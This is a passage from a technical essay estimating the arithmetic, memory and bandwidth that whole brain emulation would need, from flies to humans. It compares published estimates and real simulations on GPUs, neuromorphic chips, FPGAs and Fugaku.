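The essay's count of operations per spike is sound. Updating each of the three values takes about 25 operations, mainly to compute an exponential. Applying the spike's effects takes six more, passing the current to the neuron takes two, and finding the target and the elapsed time takes about ten. The total is 93, which the essay rounds up to 100. A synapse that receives one spike per second therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

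The program still has to update the voltage of each Hodgkin-Huxley neuron 10,000 times per second, because the voltage changes constantly and no simple formula predicts its path. The table gives the new totals, again for the detailed scenario in real time.

| Brain | FLOP/s for neurons | FLOP/s for synapses | Total FLOP/s | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 9-fold |
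| Mouse | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 68-fold |
| Macaque | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 45-fold |
| Human | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 44-fold |

Neurons now account for more than 90 percent of the arithmetic in every brain, so uncertainty in the synapse counts matters much less. The firing rate doesn't matter much either. Raising it to four spikes per second, the rate used in energy budgets for the rodent cortex, increases the human total by only 16 percent and the mouse total by 25 percent.

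Zanichelli and colleagues write that event-driven synapses reduce computation by several orders of magnitude in every organism they considered, even in the detailed scenario. Given the figures per part above, that cannot be right for the detailed scenario. Even if synapses needed no computation, the human total would fall only 47-fold and the fly's only 9-fold. The claim does fit the simple scenario. If delivering a spike to a simple synapse takes about ten operations, a human brain needs 2 to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times less than before.

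The saving also shrinks if the neurons must be modelled in more detail. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that highly realistic models may need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With one hundred compartments each, the neurons of a human brain would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, however efficiently the program handled the synapses.

For animals not in the table, Schons gives a rule of thumb that a digital neuron with its synapses needs 1 to 10 million operations per second and 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory. The detailed scenario's memory figures fall within that range, at 6 kilobytes per neuron for the fly, 50 for the mouse and 32 for the human. For arithmetic, only event-driven programs fall within the range, at 3.5 to 3.8 million operations per second per neuron. A clock-driven human brain emulation needs about 160 million per neuron.

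### How many chips each brain would need

Most large brain simulations now run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that one modern GPU could emulate a fly brain and a fairly small cluster could emulate a mouse brain. For a human brain, they pointed to Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips built by the AI company xAI, which they said could perform over 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

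That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which the H100 reaches only when it multiplies dense grids of 16-bit numbers on circuits built for that purpose. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that a brain simulation cannot use those circuits because it works through long, irregular lists of synapses. On its ordinary circuits, an H100 reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and moves about 3 terabytes per second between that memory and its processors.

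The next table divides each brain's requirements by these figures. Each column gives the number of chips needed to meet one requirement alone, so the owner has to buy the largest applicable number.

| Brain | Arithmetic, clock-driven | Bandwidth, clock-driven | Arithmetic, event-driven | Memory capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit fly | 0.07 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mouse | 270 | 12,000 | 4 | 44 |
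| Macaque | 16,000 | 690,000 | 350 | 2,600 |
| Human | 210,000 | 9 million | 4,700 | 34,000 |

Bandwidth is by far the biggest constraint on clock-driven programs. To run a human brain in real time, the chips would have to read 2,700 terabytes 10,000 times per second, and the bandwidth column does not include writing the new values back. Colossus has enough memory, but it would run the brain at least 90 times slower than real time. Even the fly would run at only about a third of real speed on an H100. Its arithmetic would take up just 7 percent of the chip's capacity, but the chip cannot read the fly's 0.8 gigabytes of data often enough.

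Schons estimates that a mouse needs about 20 GPUs and a human about 20,000. At 80 gigabytes per GPU, that gives 1.6 and 1,600 terabytes of memory, so he appears to be counting the GPUs needed to hold the emulation in memory. Clock-driven programs on so few GPUs would run much slower than real time. Schons notes that the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data.

An event-driven program can do the arithmetic for a mouse on four chips, but it still needs 44 to store the synapses, because a silent synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one. For a human, memory requires about seven times as many chips as arithmetic does.

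The essay counts only the traffic to synapses, and so concludes that memory capacity then determines the size of the machine and bandwidth no longer matters. Each arriving spike moves about 64 bytes, which adds up to 11,000 terabytes per second for a human brain. Because the synapses are scattered through memory, the chips achieve only 10 to 30 percent of their normal bandwidth, so this traffic alone would require 12,000 to 36,000 chips. At 10 percent, that is slightly more than the 34,000 needed for memory capacity.

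The essay leaves out the neurons, which the program must also read and rewrite at every step. With four values in each of five compartments, a neuron's state takes 80 bytes. Reading and writing that state 10,000 times per second would use the bandwidth of another 46,000 chips for a human brain, unless the program can keep much of it in the small, fast memory inside each processor. Together, neurons and synapses would need the bandwidth of 58,000 to 82,000 chips for a human, 4,300 to 6,200 for a macaque, and 53 to 84 for a mouse. A machine just large enough to hold a mammal's brain would therefore run it somewhat slower than real time, by a factor of up to about two and a half.

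The same omission undermines the essay's estimate that a human emulation might run at up to five times real speed on 20,000 chips. Each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons. Even with 16-bit numbers, reading their state takes about 57 microseconds, and writing it back takes another 57. To run in real time, each time step must finish within 100 microseconds, so the emulation would run slightly slower than a living brain.

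Running an emulation ten times slower than real time cuts the required bandwidth and arithmetic tenfold, but a mouse emulation would still need 44 chips, or other hardware with 3.5 terabytes of memory.

### The memory an emulation needs to learn

The totals so far are for brains with frozen weights. An emulation that forms lasting memories has to store more about each synapse, such as traces of recent spikes on both sides, the local calcium concentration, and markers for whether a change is becoming permanent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this doubles the memory from 16 to 32 bytes per synapse. That gives 1.6 gigabytes for a fly, 7 terabytes for a mouse, about 420 terabytes for a macaque and 5,400 terabytes for a human.

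Doubling is a guess about which values matter, because nobody has a validated set of learning rules for a whole brain. Each additional 32-bit value per synapse would add 680 terabytes to the human total. The estimate also covers only changes in the strength of existing synapses. An emulation that grew new connections would need spare memory for them.

The amount of extra arithmetic depends on the learning rule. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. The program needs to apply this rule only when a neuron fires, so at one spike per second it adds about 5 percent to the event-driven total for a human.

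Rules based on calcium could require much more computation and memory traffic, because the calcium level at each synapse changes continuously. If the program updates it 100 times per second, at eight operations each time, the total arithmetic for a human brain grows by nearly half, and calcium takes as much memory traffic as all the neurons. According to the essay, updating it 1,000 times per second would not change the number of chips, since memory capacity sets that number. But just reading and rewriting the calcium values that often would take the bandwidth of about 450,000 chips. Programmers would have to find a way to make these rules event-driven too, which may be feasible where calcium only fades between spikes.

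Storing synapse values as 16-bit numbers would halve the memory they use but leave the addresses the same size, so a synapse without lasting plasticity would take 10 bytes instead of 16. However, 16-bit numbers hold only about three decimal digits, which is too few for voltages close to the firing threshold or for learning rules that add up many tiny changes.

With this saving, the essay estimates that a human brain emulation that learns needs about 3,500 terabytes of memory, which takes over 40,000 chips. It estimates that the arithmetic needs about 5,000 chips, but it counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice, first by halving the number of operations and then by assuming that each chip works twice as fast. The correct figure is about 10,000 chips, still well below the number needed for memory.

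### The memory wall

Computers' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their ability to move data, a widening gap that engineers call the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years over recent decades, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of interconnects, the links between chips, 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that multiplies peak FLOP/s by about 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and interconnect bandwidth by 29. At these rates, which don't apply to prices, a tenfold improvement takes 4.2 years for arithmetic, 9.8 years for memory bandwidth and 13.7 years for interconnect bandwidth.

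The gap already limits brain simulations. Kunkel and colleagues (2014) identified interconnect bandwidth as a key bottleneck for spiking networks. Cremonesi and colleagues (2020) built models that predict a simulation's running time from its workload and hardware, and applied them to simulations ranging from single-compartment neurons with simple synapses to neurons with many compartments. Memory bandwidth and interconnect latency (the delay before a message arrives) were key bottlenecks for all of them, particularly with many neurons and many synapses per neuron. More detailed neurons require more arithmetic for each byte fetched, but evidently not enough to remove these bottlenecks.

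Latency is especially hard to deal with because adding chips does not reduce it. Spikes have to reach the chips that hold their target neurons in time for the step in which they take effect, and using more chips means coordinating more messages. The chip counts in the table assume no communication overhead, so they are minimums for the larger brains. A fly brain fits on one chip, so emulating it requires no communication between chips.

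Some engineers have tried to get around the memory wall with neuromorphic chips, which place small amounts of memory next to many simple processors and compute only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It has enough neurons for 16 mouse brains but only a little over half the synapses needed for one.

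Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 × 10¹² FLOP/s and 10 terabytes of memory. El Capitan has 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and over 5,400 terabytes, or 42,400 times the arithmetic but only 540 times the memory. By the estimates above, El Capitan has just enough memory for a human emulation capable of learning, but several times the arithmetic that an event-driven program would need.

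## How much biological detail could be left out?

Most of the requirements above are for the detailed scenario. Nobody has shown that it includes enough detail, or that a much simpler model would not work as well. This uncertainty affects the cost of running an emulation more than any other.

### Scale separation

Every emulation leaves out some of the physical detail of the brain it models. This is possible under a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, in which small, fast processes affect larger, slower ones only in ways that a model can summarise. Computers meet this condition, so a program can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without modelling the electric currents that its logic operations depend on. In a turbulent fluid, which lacks scale separation, small eddies keep altering large ones, and nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating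 the small scale too.

In the brain, the break between detail that matters and detail that can be left out might come at the synapse, where a model could replace the chemistry with a simple rule for how each spike changes the signal and the synapse's strength. It might come at a smaller scale, where a model could track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could treat a minicolumn, a small column of cortical neurons, as a single unit. If there is no break at any scale that a computer can handle, brain emulation is infeasible.

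Stimulating a single neuron can affect an animal's decision about what it has sensed, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs no longer match. But brains work despite a good deal of random noise, so an emulation only has to behave as the original might have behaved with different noise. It does not have to reproduce the exact sequence of spikes, and modelling errors smaller than the noise should not matter.

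The necessary detail also depends on what the owner wants. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of behaviour typical of its species from one that is recognisably a particular individual. Some participants at their workshop thought that individual traits would need at least level 5. The makers of early emulations will not yet know what they can safely omit, so the first files to circulate may be the most expensive to run.

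### How much computing would match a brain's abilities?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. The study, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and saw an under 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These figures assume that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth.

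The range comes from what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that brain cells exchange. A process inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing what the neuron sends to other cells, so a model can ignore or summarise everything else. Carlsmith assumes that each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, partly because one energy budget for the cortex allows an average of only 0.16. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second. In the simplest model, a spike just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike, to cover the gradual rise and fall of the current and other possible complications. Multiplying the spikes per second by the operations per spike gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

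The program must also calculate when each neuron fires, which takes about the same amount of computation. Eugene Izhikevich's neuron model reproduces a wide variety of firing patterns with 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more than the brain's tasks require. Learning is allotted the same 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike as signalling.

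Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 14,000 times lower than the clock-driven total for the detailed scenario, but much of the gap has little to do with biology. Skipping idle synapses accounts for a factor of about 44. Switching to simple neurons and synapses cuts the total by another factor of 60 to 150, to 2 to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. An efficient program would therefore need roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the simplest spiking model of a whole brain.

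The functional method estimates the computing needed for the whole brain by scaling up from a part whose job artificial systems can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second to do the work of a retina, then scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain, and it is unclear how much computing it would take to fully replicate what the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher totals. Estimates based on the visual cortex are weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

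Matching the brain's performance is a less demanding goal than emulating the brain. Carlsmith considers only whether a system produces the right outputs from its inputs, and sets aside whether it is conscious or is the same person as a particular human. A program could write software as well as a particular engineer without having her memories or making her mistakes. The difference is even clearer for a mouse, because anyone who wants a mouse emulation presumably wants it to behave like a mouse, including when it is frightened, sleepy or hungry. A mechanism that contributes nothing to solving problems may still be essential to this behavior.

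### What simple models get right

Simple neuron models predict real spikes fairly well under some conditions. In one review that Carlsmith cites, they predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. But the experimenters injected current into the cell bodies of neurons in a dish, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites.

Small circuits give stronger evidence, because biologists know what some of them are for. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that move its muscles, and models made of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons can reproduce them. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, so a model doesn't have to get every value right. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that most models cannot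 reproduce its smooth transitions from one mode to another.

The best evidence from a whole brain is the 2024 fly model, which combines real wiring with simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Its 91 percent success rate suggests that, for feeding and grooming, the wiring matters far more than the details of each cell. These are short reactions to a stimulus, though, and the model could get them right but be wrong about sleep, hunger or learning. Simple models may also seem somewhat more successful than they are, because researchers publish the circuits where the models work.

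### One cortical neuron as a deep network

The most striking evidence that neurons are complicated comes from an experiment on a single simulated cell. In a 2021 paper, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites, for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), reprints the paper.

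For comparison, a network with a single hidden unit imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron almost perfectly. The first network to imitate the layer 5 cell successfully had seven layers, each 128 channels wide, and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1 percent of the time.

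Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that depend on both the local voltage and the arriving transmitter. Active synapses close together on a dendrite can therefore reinforce each other. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. With the receptors present, only networks with about five to eight layers reached the same accuracy, among the 137 of various sizes that they trained.

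Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running one for every neuron in a human brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, some 6,000 times the event-driven total for the detailed scenario. Excluding the cerebellum, whose neurons are mostly tiny, leaves 18 billion neurons and 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 1,200 times the event-driven total. More than half of this is for the network's first layer, which mostly multiplies by zero because few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond. A program that skipped the zeros could avoid most of the first layer's calculations.

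Even the lower figure may be far too high. The researchers found a network that works, but not the smallest possible one, and they required it to predict the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond. They also trained it to match a model of a neuron rather than a living cell. No technique can record all the inputs to a living neuron, so nobody knows how often real inputs trigger these complicated effects. Carlsmith also points out that a process can take a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane does, without being able to do a supercomputer's work.

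Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that dendrites might need little extra computing because they branch like a tree, so each branch mostly combines its own inputs and passes on the result. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one nonlinear function takes about 1,010 operations. Dividing them among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, takes about 1,120. However, this compares models that process every input at every time step. In an event-driven program, updating 100 or 1,000 branches at every step could increase the computation per neuron by a factor of roughly 100 or 1,000.

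Carlsmith concluded that dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute is needed to model when neurons fire. The experiment shows that integrate-and-fire neurons leave out a real feature of the best available cell models, but it is still unknown whether behaviour depends on that feature.

### The worm, and what most models omit

Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram alone may not be enough to emulate a brain. More than three decades after the worm's connectome was published, Stephen Larson of the OpenWorm project told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

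At the detailed scenario's rates, the worm's 302 neurons and roughly 5,000 synapses need about 1.4 billion FLOP/s, and an ordinary computer could run a model hundreds of times more demanding. Worm emulations have fallen short because modellers are missing either the right values for the parts they include or entire mechanisms. The worm's record is therefore stronger evidence of how hard an emulation is to make than of how much it costs to run.

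Zanichelli and colleagues list neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), gap junctions and specific proteins among the features whose importance is still poorly understood. To find out which features an emulation needs, they recommend collecting complete structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies. The field's first standard benchmarks score models on how well they predict future neural activity from past recordings and a connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference, because a model can predict ordinary activity for the wrong reasons.

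Several of the missing mechanisms would take little computing power to run, even if they are hard to measure. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons, and they can completely change what a circuit does. But many of them act slowly and over a wide area, and a nerve ending may release just one packet of a neuropeptide, a common type of neuromodulator, about every 400 spikes. A program could probably track neuromodulators with a fraction of the computation needed to track spikes.

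Glia affect behaviour too. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes detect when the animal's efforts are failing and help switch its behaviour. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if modelling each one took as much computing as modelling an average neuron, including them would at most double the total. Glia use only about 3 percent as much energy per cell as neurons, which suggests that they process less information. But a single human astrocyte may contact two million synapses, and a model that tracked each contact separately would need much more memory.

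Gap junctions are channels through which current passes directly between cells. The program has to update them at every time step, not only when a cell spikes. If a human brain had one gap junction for every hundred ordinary synapses, and each update took three operations, they would add about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a sixth of the event-driven total.

Long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies memory, is the omitted detail most likely to make an emulation much larger if added. The earlier estimate of 32 bytes per synapse allows four extra values for learning. Some theorists argue that a synapse needs many interacting values that change at different speeds to learn new things without erasing old ones. Carlsmith cites an artificial network that used 30 extra values per connection and took only one and a half to two times as long to run. But replacing the four values with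 30, at four bytes each, would bring a synapse to 136 bytes and a human brain to 23,000 terabytes.

### Shrinking a finished emulation

Once a working emulation exists, its makers can remove parts and check whether its behaviour changes. They could prune it by deleting whole synapses. Real brains have a few very strong synapses and many weak ones, so a model might work without the weakest. Deleting half of all synapses would halve the memory needed, and deleting 90 percent would cut it to a tenth, or 350 gigabytes for a mouse and 270 terabytes for a human. Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed model of a whole brain.

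Pruning synapses would reduce memory use much more than running time, because the program must still update every neuron. With a tenth of its synapses, a human brain would fit on 3,400 H100 chips instead of 34,000. But reading and rewriting the neurons in real time would still take the bandwidth of about 46,000 chips, so the 3,400 chips would run the emulation about 14 times slower than real time.

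Many weak synapses active together can make a neuron fire, so deleting them could change the neuron's behaviour even if no single one matters. A weak synapse may also hold part of a rarely used memory, or be one that later learning would strengthen. A lightly pruned model that still behaves and learns normally would reasonably count as an emulation, since its remaining parts work as before. If 90 percent of the connectome were removed, calling the model an emulation would require much better evidence, especially if it were meant to emulate a particular individual.

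An emulation could keep every part but store its values at lower numerical precision. Carlsmith's review cites estimates that a synapse's strength holds anywhere from less than one bit of information to about five, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for signalling. Storing a frozen synapse's three values as 8-bit numbers, with its address unchanged, would cut the memory it needs from 16 bytes to 7, a factor of 2.3. Lower precision could cut memory at most fourfold unless the program also compressed the addresses, which take up 4 of the 16 bytes.

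As with 16-bit numbers, the main risk is to learning. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so a strength between 0 and 1 moves in steps of about 0.004. If a learning rule adds 0.001 at a time, ordinary rounding discards each change, and the emulation never learns. Programmers can round at random so that, on average, one such change in four produces a full step, but this adds noise. Rounding leaves the causal structure intact, and the model remains an emulation as long as the errors stay below the brain's natural noise and do not all push in the same direction.

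Distillation trains an artificial network to imitate the emulation, or part of it. The layer 5 experiment did this for one cell, and Beniaguev reports that the network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. It also worked on clustered and synchronised inputs unlike those in its training. If emulations need cells modelled in that much detail, distillation could make them far cheaper to run.

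The seven-layer network would not save memory, though. It has about 9 million weights, which take up 37 megabytes at four bytes each, whereas an average human neuron and its synapses take up 32 kilobytes in the detailed scenario. Cells of the same type would have to share one network, and each cell would still need its own synapses and about 27,000 running values. For 18 billion cells, the running values alone take up 1,900 terabytes.

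Replacing whole brain regions, or the whole brain, could save much more. If the replacement needed only Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and consisted of ordinary dense layers, a single H100 could do the arithmetic using its fastest circuits. The replacement's memory needs are unknown. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a published minimum, the synapse strengths of a human brain hold about 100 terabytes. A much smaller network would have to discard some of that information, and nobody knows how much of it affects behaviour.

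Long-term behaviour would be especially hard to distil. Many copies of the emulation could produce short examples in parallel, but at least one copy would have to run for a full simulated year to show how a mind changes over a year. Whoever did the distilling would need the full-size machine, but later owners of the distilled version would not.

Whether a distilled model is still an emulation depends on what the network replaces. If it replaces the inside of each neuron and the neurons keep their connections, the model still reproduces the brain's causal processes at the level of cells. A network trained only on the outputs of a whole brain is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, like the language model trained on a diary. It may be a very good companion or worker, but nobody could assume it would react like the original in situations outside its training.

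### What the uncertainty does to the cost

The table compares these possibilities with the detailed scenario for a human brain, run by an event-driven program with frozen weights. That baseline needs 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 2,700 terabytes. The metabolite row uses the 2008 roadmap's figures for level 6, and the glia row is based on the assumption that a glial cell needs the same computing resources as a neuron.

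| Change to the model | Arithmetic | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neurons and synapses | 60–150 times less | about the same |
| 8-bit synapse values | about the same | 2.3 times less |
| Pruning 50–90% of synapses | slightly less | 2–10 times less |
| Learning, 32 bytes per synapse | 1.05–1.5 times more | 2 times more |
| Learning, 30 extra values per synapse | up to 2 times more | 8.5 times more |
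| Glia | up to 2 times more | up to 2 times more |
| 100 compartments per neuron | 20 times more | 1.05 times more |
| Deep network for each neuron outside the cerebellum | 1,200 times more | 1.7 times more |
| Metabolites in every compartment | 30 million times more | 370 times more |

Adding detail inside neurons mostly slows an emulation down, while adding detail at synapses mostly increases the memory it needs. With 100 compartments per neuron, a human emulation would still nearly fit on the original 34,000 chips, but moving the neurons' data would make it run almost 30 times slower than real time. Simplifying the neurons would speed up the emulation but would not reduce the number of chips it needs.

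A reasonable range for the memory needed to run an emulation at any speed is from one-fifth of the baseline to ten times the baseline. The lower end assumes 8-bit values and half the synapses removed, and the upper end allows for learning with many values per synapse. That gives 0.7 to 35 terabytes for a mouse and 540 to 27,000 terabytes for a human. If memory prices are the limit, the date when an owner can run the emulation could be up to 0.7 of a decade time earlier or one decade time later, where a decade time is the time a price trend takes to improve tenfold. A fly's brain would need at most 8 gigabytes, which a home computer already has.

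The estimated dates for running an emulation in real time should allow for a wider range of arithmetic requirements, from 100 times less to 20 times more. That would move the dates between two decade times earlier and 1.3 later, where a decade time is how long the price of arithmetic takes to fall tenfold. Needing less arithmetic brings the date forward only if the owner can also afford the memory. If every cortical neuron needs a deep network, the date moves about three decade times later, though chips built for such networks would shorten that delay by about one. If behaviour depends on the chemistry inside each compartment, no private budget will cover a human emulation on any trend considered here.

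## What have real simulations needed so far?

The requirements above come from counting a brain's parts and multiplying. Researchers have also run simulations on the scale of a fly's brain, a mouse's cortex and a human brain, and the running times show how much of a computer's rated performance a brain model can use. Nearly all of these simulations use simple neuron models and synaptic weights that don't change, so they are better evidence about hardware than about biology.

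### The fruit fly

The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with an input signal *g* in place of the current term *R · I*. The signal has its own equation:

*τg · dg/dt = −g*

Each arriving spike raises or lowers *g*, which then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest, and input then has no effect on it for 2.2 milliseconds. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, counts this as a whole-brain simulation, though of a small brain with highly simplified neurons.

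The model has over 50 million synapses, but one neuron often has several synapses onto another. Every spike takes the same 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, so a program can merge these synapses into one stronger connection, which leaves about 15 million connections. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues timed the model in Brian 2, a general-purpose simulator that runs on ordinary processors. When they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, which set off a few hundred others, each simulated second took 4.4 seconds to run. When they made all the neurons fire at random, it took 10 seconds at 0.5 spikes per neuron per second and 14 seconds at 40. An 80-fold increase in spikes raised the running time by only about 40%, so Brian 2 spends most of its time on work that it repeats at every step regardless of spikes.

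The same team then moved the model to 12 of Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips. The sugar experiment took 0.054 seconds per simulated second, 82 times faster than in Brian 2. When neurons fired at random, the chips kept up with real time until about five spikes per neuron per second, but at 40 they took nearly six seconds per simulated second. Wang and colleagues checked the firing rates against Brian 2, not against flies. The rates mostly matched, although some neurons fired faster because the chips' 9-bit weights forced the team to cap the 1,091 strongest connections.

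The cheapest hardware so far is a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) used one to simulate the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. In 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits, the real-time factor averaged 0.87 and never exceeded 0.93. Constant bright input raised it to 1.08.

Memory was the main obstacle. The chip can hold 6.27 million bits, but the neurons' running values would have filled 6.83 million, so Ye compressed each neuron from 41 bits to 24. The connections stay in ordinary memory outside the chip. The program records each spike once and looks up the neuron's targets, up to 11,200 of them, only when the spike is due. This cut memory traffic by more than half without changing any result. With compression, only 42 percent of individual spikes exactly matched the uncompressed version,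 but the activity of the whole population still correlated at 0.99 or better. That is probably good enough if the fly's own noise is larger than the rounding errors, but nobody has compared the two.

In 2026, Eon Systems gave a fly model a virtual body that grooms itself, and Evan Smith gave one a body in Minecraft. A brain model controlling a robot has to keep up with its surroundings, which can't pause for it as a virtual world can. In one of Ye's tests, 8 percent of the time steps took too long even though the average was fast enough, and Ye wants to fix this before connecting the model to sensors and motors.

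### Why a scanned brain needs stored connections

In 2021 James Knight and Thomas Nowotny ran a model of the macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, on one Titan RTX graphics card. Storing the synapses at 16 bytes each would take 387 gigabytes, but the card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

Knight and Nowotny managed this by not storing the synapses, a method they call procedural connectivity. The model's wiring is random within certain rules, such as how likely a neuron in one area is to connect to a neuron in another. A computer produces random numbers with a formula that always gives the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The program can therefore give each neuron a seed, regenerate its list of targets and connection strengths whenever it fires, and then discard the list. This takes less memory but more arithmetic, which graphics cards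 have ample capacity for. The simulation was still slow. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2026), a review of simulation hardware, describes this cortex model as far from real time on all three simulators that have run it.

Eugene Izhikevich had used the same trick in 2005 to simulate 10¹¹ neurons, slightly more than a human brain has, on 27 processors. The simulation ran 4.2 million times slower than real time, so one simulated second took about seven weeks.

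A scanned brain's connections cannot be regenerated from a seed, because no known formula produces them. It takes about 26 bits to record which of a mouse's 70 million neurons a synapse leads to, so storing the targets of 220 billion synapses takes 0.7 terabytes, not counting the synapses' strengths. A 64-bit seed can select only one of 2⁶⁴ wirings, and the chance that any of them matches a particular mouse is effectively zero. Regularities in real wiring would allow some compression, but the file must still contain the details that distinguish one animal from another. Ye also notes that connectomes require storage for every connection.

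A regenerated synapse always returns with its original strength, so a program would have to store every change made by learning. In an animal with a lifetime of memories, that might mean storing changes for most synapses.

Random networks also pass tests that depend little on any particular connection. Senk and colleagues report that replacing individual synapse strengths with averages in a standard model of a small patch of cortex left the correlations between neurons unchanged. Such a result is useful for studying cortex in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants an emulation with a mouse's memories, which probably depend on which synapses are strong.

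A genome holds far less information than a connectome, so compact rules must guide how a brain first wires itself. A generic emulation of a newborn animal might one day grow its wiring from these rules, but nobody knows them in enough detail.

Programmers can compress a stored connectome if its weights don't change. On Loihi 2, Wang and colleagues let inputs to a neuron share one memory entry when they had the same strength and delay. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the fly brain fitted on 12 chips. Their other method needed 20 chips and left out some connections. An emulation that learned would lose this saving as the strengths of its synapses came to differ.

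### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

The most detailed large simulation is a model of the whole mouse cortex, which a Japanese and American team ran in 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to Neulite, the website for the team's software, the model has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, but the neurons are "perisomatic", meaning that they have active ion channels only around the cell body. Their dendrites are passive, so the model leaves out the NMDA effects that made the layer 5 cell so hard to imitate.

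Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told the technology news site GeekWire that one simulated second took at most 32 seconds to run. He added that even much smaller simulations with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and only crude sensory input. It has 86 connected regions, according to the Allen Institute's announcement (Dueweke, 2025). The team had to build the wiring from databases of cell types and regional connections, so the announcement goes too far in calling the model a virtual copy of a mouse cortex. Arkhipov warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

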